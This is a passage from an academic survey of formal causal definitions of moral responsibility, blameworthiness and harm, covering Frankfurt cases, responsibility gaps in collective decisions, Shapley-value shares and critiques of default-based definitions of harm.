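Saving a drowning man may require the rescuer to risk his own life. The word "reasonable" could exclude such demands, much as the cost term does in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. In the published version of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees make the third condition precise with what they call an avoidance potential.

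They use the NESS test for the second condition. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each of two simultaneous fatal shots is therefore a cause, because it was sufficient by itself.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, translates these conditions into causal models, where the third condition requires the agent to believe that some other act would have been less likely to cause the outcome. He objects with a case in which two assassins each control one switch of a bomb that explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks the first is 60% likely to turn on switch 1, and he turns on switch 2. The first leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

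The second assassin is clearly responsible. But a detonator in the wiring works only if switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, so if switch 1 had been on, leaving switch 2 off would also have been a cause of the explosion.

| Second assassin's act | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his act causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns switch 2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leaves switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

He chose the act that was less likely to cause the explosion, so he fails the condition and does not count as responsible, even though he knowingly made the explosion certain.

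Beckers could instead require the agent to believe that another act would have made the outcome less likely, which is what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's $\delta$ measures. But if two assassins shoot the same victim, and each is certain that the other will shoot, neither believes that he could have lowered the chance of death. Nobody would then be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. He therefore combines the two ideas. An agent who does $a$ is responsible for an outcome if $a$ causes it and the agent believes that some alternative $a'$ would either

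- have made the outcome less likely; or
- have left it equally likely but been less likely to cause it.

This gives the right result for the bomber and for both assassins. To measure the degree of responsibility, Beckers compares the agent's act with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely (or, in a tie, the one least likely to cause it). The degree is the difference in the probability of the outcome plus $\alpha$ times any increase in the probability of causing it, where $\alpha$ is a weight. Suppose one assassin shoots 95% of the time and his partner 5%, both know this, and this time both shoot. The first assassin raised the victim's chance of death from 0.05 to 1, so his degree is $0.95+\alpha$. His partner raised it from 0.95 to 1, so his degree is $0.05+\alpha$. The degree can exceed 1, so it isn't on the same scale as Chockler and Halpern's.

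Beckers also rejects the modified definition of actual cause. Suppose A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot, so C shoots the prisoner with his own gun. C would have held his fire if B had tried to shoot, so the prisoner would have lived if B had tried to shoot and A hadn't loaded the gun. The modified definition therefore counts A's loading and B's not shooting together as a cause, which makes A's loading part of a cause of the death even though B's gun was never fired. On Beckers's definition, A is neither a cause of the death nor responsible for it.

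### Agents who could not have prevented the outcome

Many philosophers have held that a person is morally responsible for something only if he could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* supports this with the case of Kurt, who takes John's lunch. If Kurt had to act as he did, blaming him no longer seems appropriate.

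Harry Frankfurt's counterexamples from 1969 have produced an enormous literature. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Jones doesn't know that Black was watching him and would have got him to shoot Smith if he hadn't used poison. Smith would have died either way, but Jones still seems responsible. Let $J$ be 1 if Jones poisons Smith, $B$ be 1 if Black makes Jones shoot him, and $D$ be 1 if Smith dies. Then

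$$B=1-J,\qquad D=\max(J,B).$$

This is a case of preemption. If we set $J$ to 0 and hold $B$ at its actual value of 0, Smith lives, so the poisoning is an actual cause of his death. Since we changed no other variable, Jones's degree of responsibility is 1. If we rule out the possibility that Black sees no poisoning and still does nothing, we could imagine him absent instead, which is one change, so the degree would be 1/2. Chockler and Halpern allow both treatments in a similar case.

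Jones's blameworthiness depends on what he believes. If he thinks Black would succeed with probability $q$, then he believes that poisoning Smith raises the probability of Smith's death from $q$ to 1, so his blameworthiness is $1-q$. It is 1 if he has never heard of Black and 0 if he is certain that Black would succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the result of 0 reasonable. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, and add that nobody could be completely certain of such an outcome.

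They also say that a Jones who is certain about Black still intends to kill Smith. By their definition, this is true only if Jones has some reason to prefer poisoning Smith himself, such as not wanting Black to manipulate him. If Jones doesn't care how Smith dies, not poisoning him is just as good for Jones even when no variables are held fixed. No set of variables can then meet the second condition, so by the definition Jones intends no outcome. This seems wrong for someone who poisons his victim because he wants him dead.

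Under Beckers's definition, Jones is responsible in both versions. If he doesn't know about Black, he believes that he could have made Smith's death less likely. When he is certain about Black, he believes that Smith will die either way, but also that not poisoning Smith wouldn't cause the death. He is still responsible because he passed up an act that he believed was less likely to cause the outcome.

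Braham and van Hees also claim to handle Frankfurt's case. Beckers disputes this because their model represents people's strategies rather than their acts. Black's strategy of stepping in if necessary then counts as a cause of the death, although he never did anything. According to Beckers, Braham and van Hees admit this limitation but say it doesn't matter when the question is about Jones.

### Failures to act

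All of these definitions can count an omission as a cause, and they all need a way to avoid counting too many omissions. If someone promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, the plant dies because of his omission. But it would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. Braham and van Hees avoid blaming her by leaving her out of the game they use to model the case, so they decide whose omissions count when they choose the players.

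Halpern's solution is more explicit. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy fails to treat him. Any of the 100 could have cured him, so on the but-for test each doctor's omission is a cause with degree 1. Halpern ranks possible situations by how normal they are and considers only those at least as normal as what actually happened. Assigned doctors normally treat their patients and other doctors normally don't, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's illness.

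Norms of this kind can include moral judgements, and Halpern concedes that a modeller could use them to deny any causal claim. If we say that the other 99 doctors aren't causes because they had no duty to treat Billy, we can't then use the lack of causation to explain why they aren't responsible.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula doesn't rank situations. If a doctor is 95% confident that Billy's own doctor will treat him, her blameworthiness for not treating him is at most 0.05. If she could cure him with little sacrifice and knows that nobody else will treat him, her blameworthiness is close to 1, whether or not he is her patient. That seems right if she is standing next to his bed, but the formula ignores the special duty of the doctor assigned to him.

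Beckers points out another problem with omissions. Suppose the first of two assassins doesn't shoot, and the second assassin's bullet kills the victim. If the first had shot, the victim would have collapsed and the second bullet would have missed. Under the ordinary NESS test, extended to chains of causes, the first assassin's failure to shoot caused the death because it led to the second bullet hitting. Beckers also requires that some alternative would not have caused the outcome along the same causal path or part of it. The first assassin's only alternative was to shoot, which would have killed the victim along part of that path, so not shooting is not a cause of the death.

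### Equal intentions and unequal luck

Two people can do the same thing for the same reasons and get different results. Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgement of them depends on factors outside their control. The firing squad is an example, since all ten marksmen had the same beliefs and acted in the same way, but only one killed the prisoner. The table compares this case with those of Jones and the two assassins, ignoring costs.

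| Agent | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness | Responsible, according to Beckers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, unaware of Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Jones, certain that Black would succeed | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| One of two assassins who shoot at once, each certain of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | yes |
| Marksman with the live bullet | 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 | yes |
| Marksman with a blank | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 | no |

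All the marksmen have the same blame and the same blameworthiness because both measures use only what an agent believed before acting. Neither would change even if all the guns had misfired. Degree of responsibility and Beckers's definition depend on who actually killed the prisoner. If a marksman is wrongly certain that he has a blank, his degree of responsibility is 1 and his degree of blame is 0. If he is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet, the numbers are reversed.

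Someone who thinks luck should make no moral difference can therefore use the measures based on beliefs. But those measures depend on another kind of luck, which is what the agent happens to know about other people. An assassin who is certain that his partner will shoot has a blameworthiness of 0, while one who thinks he is acting alone has a blameworthiness of 1, even though both want the victim dead and both shoot him. Beckers holds both responsible, but to different degrees.

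### Control, history and desert

These definitions assume that agents have the kind of control that responsibility requires. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the problem of free will and assume that people always have choices. Beckers assumes that the control condition is met, and suggests that an AI system has control over any action that results from the correct operation of its program. Braham and van Hees require autonomy but leave open whether autonomy requires free will.

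The philosophical dispute continues. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) defends the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have acted otherwise on some occasion. The causal models above don't test this principle, because Jones could have refrained from poisoning Smith, even though he couldn't have prevented Smith's death. In the more common version of Frankfurt's case, Black would have made Jones perform the same act. Beckers thinks the same analysis applies. But if Jones had only one possible act, then by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he didn't intend to perform it, just as someone with epilepsy doesn't intend to have a seizure.

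The formulas also leave out an agent's history. Suppose that Black, instead of waiting, had secretly changed Jones's preferences the week before so that Jones wanted to poison Smith. This Jones has the same options, beliefs and utilities as a Jones who came to hate Smith on his own, so all the formulas give the same results for both. Braham and van Hees could deny that the manipulated Jones's choice was autonomous, but they take autonomy as given and don't define it. They say we might condemn the murderer Robert Harris, whose sadistic behaviour people have traced to childhood abuse, without holding him accountable.

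Finally, the definitions don't determine what anyone deserves. Bob's blameworthiness of 0.54 is higher than it would have been if he had thrown the rope, but we can't infer from it whether to punish him, or how severely. Compensation doesn't follow directly from the numbers either. If two people throw rocks at a $100 bottle and hit it at the same moment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern ask whether each should pay $50, and note that American courts sometimes don't use degrees of responsibility in this sense.

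## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility add up to 1 for the two people who hit the bottle, but to 6 for the winning side in the 6–5 vote. Under other definitions the total can be zero, so several people can bring about a harm together without any of them being responsible for it.

### Two factories and a river

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, adapt an example from Halpern. Factories A and B can each dump a pollutant into a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Suppose both factories decide at the same time, and both dump everything they have. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome that happened if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

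| A's pollutant | B's pollutant | Could A alone have saved the fish? | Could B? | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | yes | no | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | yes | yes | both |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | no | no | neither |

In the last row, no individual is responsible for the bad outcome, which is called a responsibility gap or responsibility void. Some writers also use the term for harm done by agents that lack moral agency, such as animals, small children and perhaps AI systems, but that is a separate problem. The middle row shows diffusion of responsibility, where several agents are responsible at once. The drawback is that each factory can then blame the other.

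The words "whatever the others did" make this definition demanding. If both factories have 20 kg and only A dumps, A still isn't responsible, because it couldn't have stopped B from dumping too. Yet A's pollutant killed the fish, which would have lived without it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) avoids this result by proving that a group's choices are an actual cause of an outcome, on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model specifies. If B doesn't dump, A alone could have saved the fish. If both dump 20 kg, only the two together could have saved them, as with the two gunmen. Treating the others this way narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

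Another way to shrink the gap is to have the agents act in turn. If B sees what A has done before deciding, B is responsible whenever it dumps and A hasn't, because B could then have kept the river clean. A gap remains only where A dumps. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules work like this, determining who has to give way so that one particular driver is responsible for a crash.

The order in which agents act can greatly affect who is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a salsa team made up of Ann, Bob and Charles, who each own a red, a white and a blue costume. The judges disqualify the team unless Ann's costume matches one of the men's. Suppose it matches neither. If all three chose at the same time, nobody is responsible. If Ann chose first, both men are responsible, because each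 could have matched her. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched either of them.

But no order of decisions can close the gap in their other example, where a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support his petition. If the board decides first and refuses, it can say that it couldn't have guaranteed clemency, and the governor can say that it was already too late. A refusal here plays the same role as dumping in the case of the two factories with 20 kg each. Taking turns also can't remove diffusion that exists when everyone chooses at once, because anyone who could have prevented the outcome then can still prevent it.

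### Elected dictators

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) ask which procedures have no gap. They consider decisions with a yes-or-no outcome, any number of steps, and agents who know everything that has happened so far. An agent is a dictator at some point in the procedure if, from there, she can guarantee whichever outcome she chooses. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every possible course of it includes a point where some agent is a dictator. They prove that a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

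A procedure with a dictator has no gaps, because the dictator could have prevented whatever happened. For the converse, suppose that at the first point in a decision where anybody can guarantee an outcome, Ann can guarantee Yes but not No. If she plays for Yes, the others can act so that she never becomes able to guarantee No. Nobody else can become able to guarantee No either, because Ann can still guarantee Yes. The outcome is then Yes, although nobody could have guaranteed No at any point, so there is a gap. In a procedure without gaps, Ann must therefore be able to guarantee either outcome, which makes her a dictator.

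A dictator in this sense doesn't have to make the decision. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can answer a question himself or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result. The dean could have chosen either answer himself, so he is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves a similar result about diffusion. With two agents, the only way to avoid diffusion is for one of them to be a dictator from the start. With more than two, every procedure that avoids diffusion is an elected dictatorship.

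These theorems are less discouraging than they sound, because they cover responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. If two factories have 10 kg each, there is no gap when the fish die, and neither factory is a dictator. There is a gap when the fish live, since neither factory could have killed them alone. If the factories have 20 kg each and choose simultaneously, nobody is responsible when the fish die, so there is no diffusion. But both are responsible when the fish live, because either could have killed them. Naumov and Tao's example of a nuclear launch shows the same contrast. The President has to authorise the launch, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have stopped it. Nobody is responsible if there is no launch, even if the country is under attack, because nobody could have guaranteed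 one.

Someone who designs a procedure may care only about who is responsible if things go wrong. Suppose the dean can veto a proposal but can't adopt it, and any proposal he doesn't veto goes to the committee. If the committee adopts a bad proposal, only the dean is responsible, although he was never a dictator.

Jiang and Naumov also consider only bad outcomes, in procedures where each agent acts once in a fixed order. They say many non-trivial procedures of this kind avoid both gaps and diffusion. But a short argument shows that these are also elected dictatorships, unless the bad outcome is impossible. If the first agent can guarantee the good outcome, she is responsible whenever the bad one occurs. Avoiding diffusion then requires that no later agent could have prevented it, so her choice must determine the outcome. If she can't guarantee the good outcome, she is never responsible, and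 the same reasoning applies to the next agent. The argument fails for the dean with a veto only because the committee members vote simultaneously. If they voted openly in turn and the first two disagreed, the last could also stop the proposal.

Checking a large procedure for these problems is also hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for diffusion is $\Pi_2$-complete and checking for gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete. The subscript counts the alternating blocks of "for every choice" and "there is a choice" in the question, and computer scientists believe that each extra block makes a problem harder. Checking that a procedure has neither problem is $\Pi_2$-complete, so by this measure it is easier than checking for gaps alone.

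Naumov and Tao's theorem about gaps also fails if there are more than two outcomes. Suppose Bob rules out one of three options while Ann, without knowing which, chooses the first or second of those that remain. Bob could have prevented any particular result, but neither of them could have guaranteed one. The theorem needs changes if people lack information. When Bob draws one of two straws from Ann's hand, drawing the other would have given the other result, but he didn't know which straw would give which result. Naumov and Tao hold a person responsible only if that person knew how to prevent the outcome. A dictator who knows how to bring about either outcome is then enough to avoid a gap, but no longer necessary.

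Earlier work on responsibility gaps concentrated on the "discursive dilemma". Suppose three people judge a job candidate on three criteria, and each finds her unacceptable on a different one. The vote on every criterion is 2–1 in her favour, so the committee hires someone all its members consider unacceptable. Hardly anyone can guarantee a result in such a vote, so Braham and van Hees, and later Duijf and Van De Putte, asked instead whether each person took the action most likely to prevent the outcome. Naumov and Tao report that Braham and van Hees still found dictatorship to be the only procedure of this type that avoids both gaps and "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different aspects of the result.

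### Responsibility for the gap itself

When A acts first and both factories have 20 kg, A can't guarantee that the fish live. It can guarantee that there is no gap by not dumping, because B will then be responsible if the fish die. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A *second-order responsible* when it dumps, because it could have prevented a situation in which nobody is responsible. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair had assigned a reviewer, that reviewer would be responsible, so a chair who never assigned one is second-order responsible.

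The definition can be repeated. Suppose three factories with 20 kg each act in the order A, B, C.

| Who dumps | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| only C | C | first |
| B (and perhaps C), but not A | B | second |
| A (and perhaps others) | A | third |

In the last case, B and C can't prevent a second-order gap, because A has already acted. Jiang and Naumov prove that if $n$ agents each act once in turn, and some combination of choices would have been acceptable, somebody is always responsible at order $n$ or below. Sometimes a lower order is enough. For example, if A has 20 kg and the others have 10 kg each, second-order responsibility leaves no gaps. Checking whether order $d$ is enough is $\Pi_{2d+1}$-complete, so it gets harder as $d$ increases.

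The main alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. If A keeps its 20 kg and the other two dump theirs, that group is B and C together. Jiang and Naumov object that this leaves B and C free to blame each other, whereas second-order responsibility falls on B.

Their method of higher-order responsibility reliably identifies someone as responsible, but it can excuse too many others. If all three factories dump, A is the only one responsible at any order, only because it acted first, even though B and C each released enough to kill the fish. Beckers, by contrast, holds both assassins responsible when they shoot at the same moment.

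### Averaging over orders of joining

A court that has to divide damages needs shares. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time. Each agent's marginal contribution is the change in the group's value when that agent joins, and the Shapley value is the average of this over all possible orders. With $n$ agents, and $v(S)$ for the value of a group $S$, agent $i$ gets

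$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(B_i\cup\{i\})-v(B_i)\big],$$

where $B_i$ is the set of agents who come before $i$ in the order.

Suppose factory A dumps 20 kg of pollutant, and factories B and C dump 10 kg each. A group of factories has value 1 if its pollutant is enough to kill the fish and 0 if not.

| Order | Total after each joins (kg) | Who brings it to 15 kg |
|---|---|---|
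| A, B, C | 20, 30, 40 | A |
| A, C, B | 20, 30, 40 | A |
| B, A, C | 10, 30, 40 | A |
| C, A, B | 10, 30, 40 | A |
| B, C, A | 10, 20, 40 | C |
| C, B, A | 10, 20, 40 | B |

A makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The shares are the same if we start with all three factories dumping, have them stop one at a time, and ask which one saves the fish by stopping.

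Other measures divide responsibility differently in this case. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all three factories the same degree of responsibility, because each becomes decisive once one other factory stops.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the pollutant | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

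### Outcomes that depend on chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the method to outcomes that depend on chance. The value of a group is now the probability of the outcome when its members do what they actually did, assuming that agents outside the group do whatever makes the outcome least likely.

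In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop. If car 2 brakes, its chance of failing to stop is 0.6. Neither brakes, so they are certain to crash.

| Group | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| both cars | – | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
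| car 2 | car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| nobody | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Car 1 raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second. Its share of responsibility is the average of these increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. Car 2's increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the probability of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both cars had done their best.

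You are counterfactually responsible for an outcome if you could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Mu and Najib instead measure what you added to a group when everyone outside it did their best to prevent the outcome. Their method therefore leaves no responsibility gap for the two factories with 20 kg each. Each could have killed the fish even if the other had kept the river clean, so each gets 1/2.

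Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes are better, so it gave up a greater chance of avoiding the crash. If its brakes never failed, its share would rise to 0.8 and car 2's would fall to 0.2. The owner of car 2 therefore benefits from having bad brakes, unless the model also includes the decision to drive with them in the snow. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both shares are zero.

Mu and Najib prove that agents who contribute equally get equal shares of responsibility, that agents who contribute nothing get none, and that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the outcome's probability. They also claim that broadening the outcome never lowers anyone's share, as long as the broader outcome isn't inevitable, but this can't be right in general. Suppose a car turns left and is certain to be late, when turning right would have carried a 0.2 risk of being late. Its responsibility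 for being late is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If there is also an independent 0.5 chance of rain, the probability of "late or raining" is 1 if the car turns left and 0.6 if it turns right, so its responsibility for the broader outcome is only 0.4.

### Finding faults in a system

The agents can be parts of a computer system rather than people. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to explain a system's failure by dividing responsibility for it among the system's states. They start from one run that broke a requirement, such as a rule that the system must never reach an error state, and treat each state as a player who chooses the next transition. A group of states has value 1 if its members could have made the system meet the requirement by choosing differently while the other states on the run repeated their choices. States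 that the run never visited are assumed to help meet the requirement in an optimistic version of the method, and to work against it in a pessimistic version.

In one example, the error is already unavoidable in the last state before it, so controlling that state alone achieves nothing. Controlling the state before that would have let the system loop safely forever. The method can therefore identify the state where the system could still have avoided the error, even if that state comes well before the failure.

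In another example, either of two states could have prevented the error alone, and two further states could have prevented it only together. The Shapley value gives the first two states 5/12 each and the other two 1/12 each. A measure like Chockler and Halpern's, based on the smallest group in which a state is decisive, would give 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it takes account of every group. Under the smallest-group measure, a state that is decisive in one small group can outrank a state that is decisive in hundreds of slightly larger ones.

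They also tested the method on a model of a medical lab that sometimes reported too many clean samples. The model has more than 1.7 million states, which they grouped into 53 players, each a component or an action. Checking every combination is feasible only for up to about 30 players, so their algorithm first finds the players with any responsibility. In less than 30 seconds, it assigned half the responsibility to centrifuge 5 and half to the scheduler. The centrifuge had a bug, a "less than or equal to" sign in place of an equals sign, which could make it stop too early. The scheduler worked as intended but got half the responsibility because it could have avoided sending samples to that centrifuge. As this example shows, a Shapley share measures power over the outcome rather than fault, so it is useful to an engineer looking for places to intervene.

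### What shares leave out

Mu and Najib reasonably argue that shares of responsibility can total less than 1, because nobody is responsible for the part of a risk that nobody could have avoided. Totals above 1 may also make sense, since responsibility may not be a fixed quantity to divide up. If a hundred people must each turn a key to release a poison, any one of them could have stopped it, and Chockler and Halpern give each a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value gives each 1/100, so a conspirator could reduce his share by adding a hundred more people with keys. Dividing the total this way makes sense for damages, since a victim shouldn't collect the same damages a hundred times, but it seems wrong for blame.

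Shares also don't show how the members of a group depended on each other. Two factories with 10 kg each get 1/2 each, and so do two factories with 20 kg each. In the first case, either factory could have saved the fish, while in the second, they could have done so only by acting together. The Shapley value is thus the same for diffusion and for a gap. The 20 kg factories failed to coordinate as a pair, and neither factory's half reflects that. A defender of shares could reply that they only have to settle who owes what, and that the values $v(S)$ already record what each group could do. But those values are in the model, and averaging them into shares removes that information.

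The hardest cases are harms that a huge number of people cause by each doing something trivial. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, distinguishes cases with a sharp threshold, where a single act could be decisive, from cases without one. Suppose thirty factories each dump 1 kg of pollutant into a river. If the fish die once the total reaches 15 kg, a factory that doesn't know what the others will do has some chance of adding the fatal kilogram, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can count that chance as blameworthiness. But there may be no fact about exactly how much pollutant makes a river harmful. It may then be indeterminate whether one more kilogram plays any causal role, and the article argues that it is hard to show, by appealing to difference-making or expected outcomes, that anyone has a reason not to dump.

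The Shapley value gives each of the thirty factories a share of 1/30 wherever we draw the line between 1 and 30 kg, because the factories are interchangeable. With unequal factories, the shares can depend on the line. The factory with 20 kg gets 2/3 if the threshold is 15 kg, but only 1/3 if it is 8 kg, because each of the three factories could then kill the fish alone. Even when the share is 1/30 regardless of the line, it only divides responsibility after the event. It doesn't give a factory a reason to hold back when the twenty-nine others are going to dump anyway.

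The article's answer relies on an account of causation in terms of security. Roughly, an outcome is more secure the more things would have to be different for it not to happen. With a threshold of 15 kg, sixteen of the thirty factories would have to stop dumping to save the fish, but if only twenty-nine dumped, fifteen would have to stop. Each factory that dumps therefore makes the death of the fish more secure, and the article argues that this gives each factory a *pro tanto* reason not to dump, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. This holds for any threshold the total has already passed, because each extra kilogram adds one to the number of factories that would have to stop.

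This explains how a contribution can matter even if it changes neither the outcome nor its probability, but the number of factories doesn't measure how strong the reason is. The thousandth factory to dump 1 kg adds as much to that number as the thirtieth, although by then the fish are far beyond saving.

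## Whether the definitions capture the moral concepts

Cases like the poisoned river can show that a definition gives a wrong answer, but not what a good definition has to achieve in general. Ben Bradley, who devised the cases of the heart attack and the golf clubs, published a list of general requirements for theories of harm in 2012. As Rabenberg reports it, a theory should have:

1. *Extensional adequacy*: it finds harm where there evidently is harm, and none where there evidently isn't.
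2. *Ontological neutrality*: it allows different sorts of beings to cause harm and to suffer it.
3. *Amorality*: it doesn't presuppose that harming is wrong.
4. *Unity*: it explains what all harms have in common.
5. *Axiological neutrality*: it doesn't presuppose a particular theory of well-being.
6. *Prudential importance*: it makes harm something worth caring about when you decide what is good for you.
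7. *Normative importance*: it makes harm the sort of thing that moral rules could sensibly restrict, even where breaking the rule would do more good.

Rabenberg accepts the first five, but only as guidelines. He uses ontological neutrality against Shiffrin's view that harm is a conflict with a person's will. He doubts mice have wills but is sure they can suffer harm. He also thinks breaking a person's arm harms them even if they are too depressed to will anything.

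He is less sure about the last two. If a harm has to be worth much thought, a mosquito bite isn't a harm. If there has to be a strict moral rule against harm, and not just some reason to avoid it, minor harms are excluded too. It is also hard to see how a theory could include a strict rule against harming without presupposing that harming is wrong.

### How the causal definitions do

| Requirement | Beckers and colleagues (default utility) | Richens and colleagues (default action) |
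|---|---|---|
| Extensional adequacy | disputed | disputed |
| Ontological neutrality | met | disputed for natural events |
| Amorality | disputed | fails where a duty sets the default |
| Unity | met by the formula, disputed for the defaults | same |
| Axiological neutrality | met | met |
| Prudential importance | met for the four buttons, fails for the first fan's pill | met if the default action stays the same |
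| Normative importance | disputed | disputed |

It is hard to judge whether the definitions give the right verdicts, because whoever applies a definition also chooses the default. If the default utility is at the top of the scale, an act harms someone whenever it causes a worse outcome for her than some alternative would have. Lowering the default can only remove harms. A low enough default therefore gives the verdict "no harm" in every case, and so does a default action identical to the act. When either definition gives the verdict we share, that Batman didn't harm Robin by keeping the clubs, this is evidence for the definition only if there was an independent reason to choose that default.

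A mouse can suffer harm under both definitions, since a utility function can describe how well it is doing. Beckers and colleagues say that forest fires can cause harm just as people can, and that it is difficult to choose a default action for a fire. But Richens and colleagues allow the default to be an event, and "no fire" seems an obvious choice. The difficulty arises only if duties are supposed to determine the default, because a fire has no duties.

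As for unity, each definition applies one formula to every case, but the reasons for choosing a default vary, as they did for Robin's clubs and the waiter's tip. Johansson and Risberg point out that murder is a single concept even though there are many ways to murder someone, because all murders are intentional and wrongful killings. The defaults might similarly have something in common, such as being the level of well-being a person can reasonably claim. But that is a moral notion, so relying on it would make the definitions unified but no longer amoral.

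The utility function is an input, so neither definition presupposes a particular theory of well-being. In *Harm: The counterfactual comparative account, the omission and pre-emption problems, and well-being*, de Villiers-Botha (2018) calls the counterfactual account's neutrality about well-being an illusion. The causal definitions explicitly require a view of well-being, since they can't be applied until someone supplies the utilities.

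Whether harm defined this way matters morally depends on whether there is a right default. Johansson and Risberg doubt that harm could matter morally if it varied with the contrast, and the same doubt applies to defaults. If leaving no tip is harmful on one default and harmless on another, and there is no reason to prefer either default, a rule against harming waiters doesn't help a diner decide whether to tip.

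### The charge of circularity

The doubts about amorality add up to an argument that the definitions are circular:

1. Keeping the golf clubs and leaving no tip in the United States can have the same equations and the same utilities, but people judge only the second to be a harm.
2. A definition that agrees with both judgements must therefore get the difference from the default.
3. The reason for choosing a default is what the person was entitled to, or what the agent was obliged to do.
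4. Judgements about entitlements and obligations are judgements about what people owe each other.
5. A definition of harm is supposed to help explain what people owe each other, so it can't take such judgements as inputs.

The definitions therefore can't explain the moral difference between harming and failing to benefit. Someone who wants to know whether the waiter has a complaint must first decide whether he has a claim to a tip. This problem concerns justification, whereas the circularity that critics might see in Johansson and Risberg's own account concerns the meanings of words.

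Premises 1 and 2 are secure. One could avoid them by doing without a default. Richens and colleagues mention taking the largest harm over all possible default actions instead, but they find this undesirable in every example they consider. On that measure, keeping the clubs would cause a harm of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and failing to benefit someone would again count as harming them.

For Richens and colleagues, premise 3 is sometimes plainly true. They say that Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, because she has no ethical obligation to give them to him. Beckers and colleagues deny that their own default depends on obligations, and say that a judgement of harm is morally neutral. They support this with a case in which Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, and Eve robs Robin only because he isn't holding a club. Suppose Robin's utility is 0.7 with the clubs, 0.6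 without them, and 0.2 if Eve robs him. The default is 0.6 whether or not there is a robber, so Batman does no harm by keeping the clubs if nobody robs Robin, but does a harm of 0.4 if Eve does. His obligations are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Batman needn't be to blame for this harm.

Beckers and colleagues make a similar reply to Richens and colleagues' claim that stealing is harmful even if someone reimburses the victim. They think this claim makes sense only if "harmful" means something close to "blameworthy".

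So a default utility can give different answers where the agent's duties are the same, but we may still need a moral judgement to choose the 0.6. To test whether we do, we can try some rules for setting the default on three cases. In the third, guards beat a prisoner every evening, which lowers his utility from 0.5 to 0.3.

| Rule for setting the default | Golf clubs, with no reason to expect them | No tip, in the United States | The evening beating |
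|---|---|---|---|
| The person's level just before the act | no harm | no harm | harm |
| The level that usually results | no harm | harm | no harm |
| The best level any alternative would give | harm | harm | harm |
| The level the person is entitled to | no harm | harm, if waiters have a claim to tips | harm |

Most people would presumably say that only the clubs case involves no harm, and none of the three non-moral rules gives that result. Beckers and colleagues base the waiter's default on custom, a plain fact about restaurants, but custom gives the wrong answer for the prisoner. Entitlement does best, as premise 3 predicts. A more complicated non-moral rule might do as well, but nobody has proposed one.

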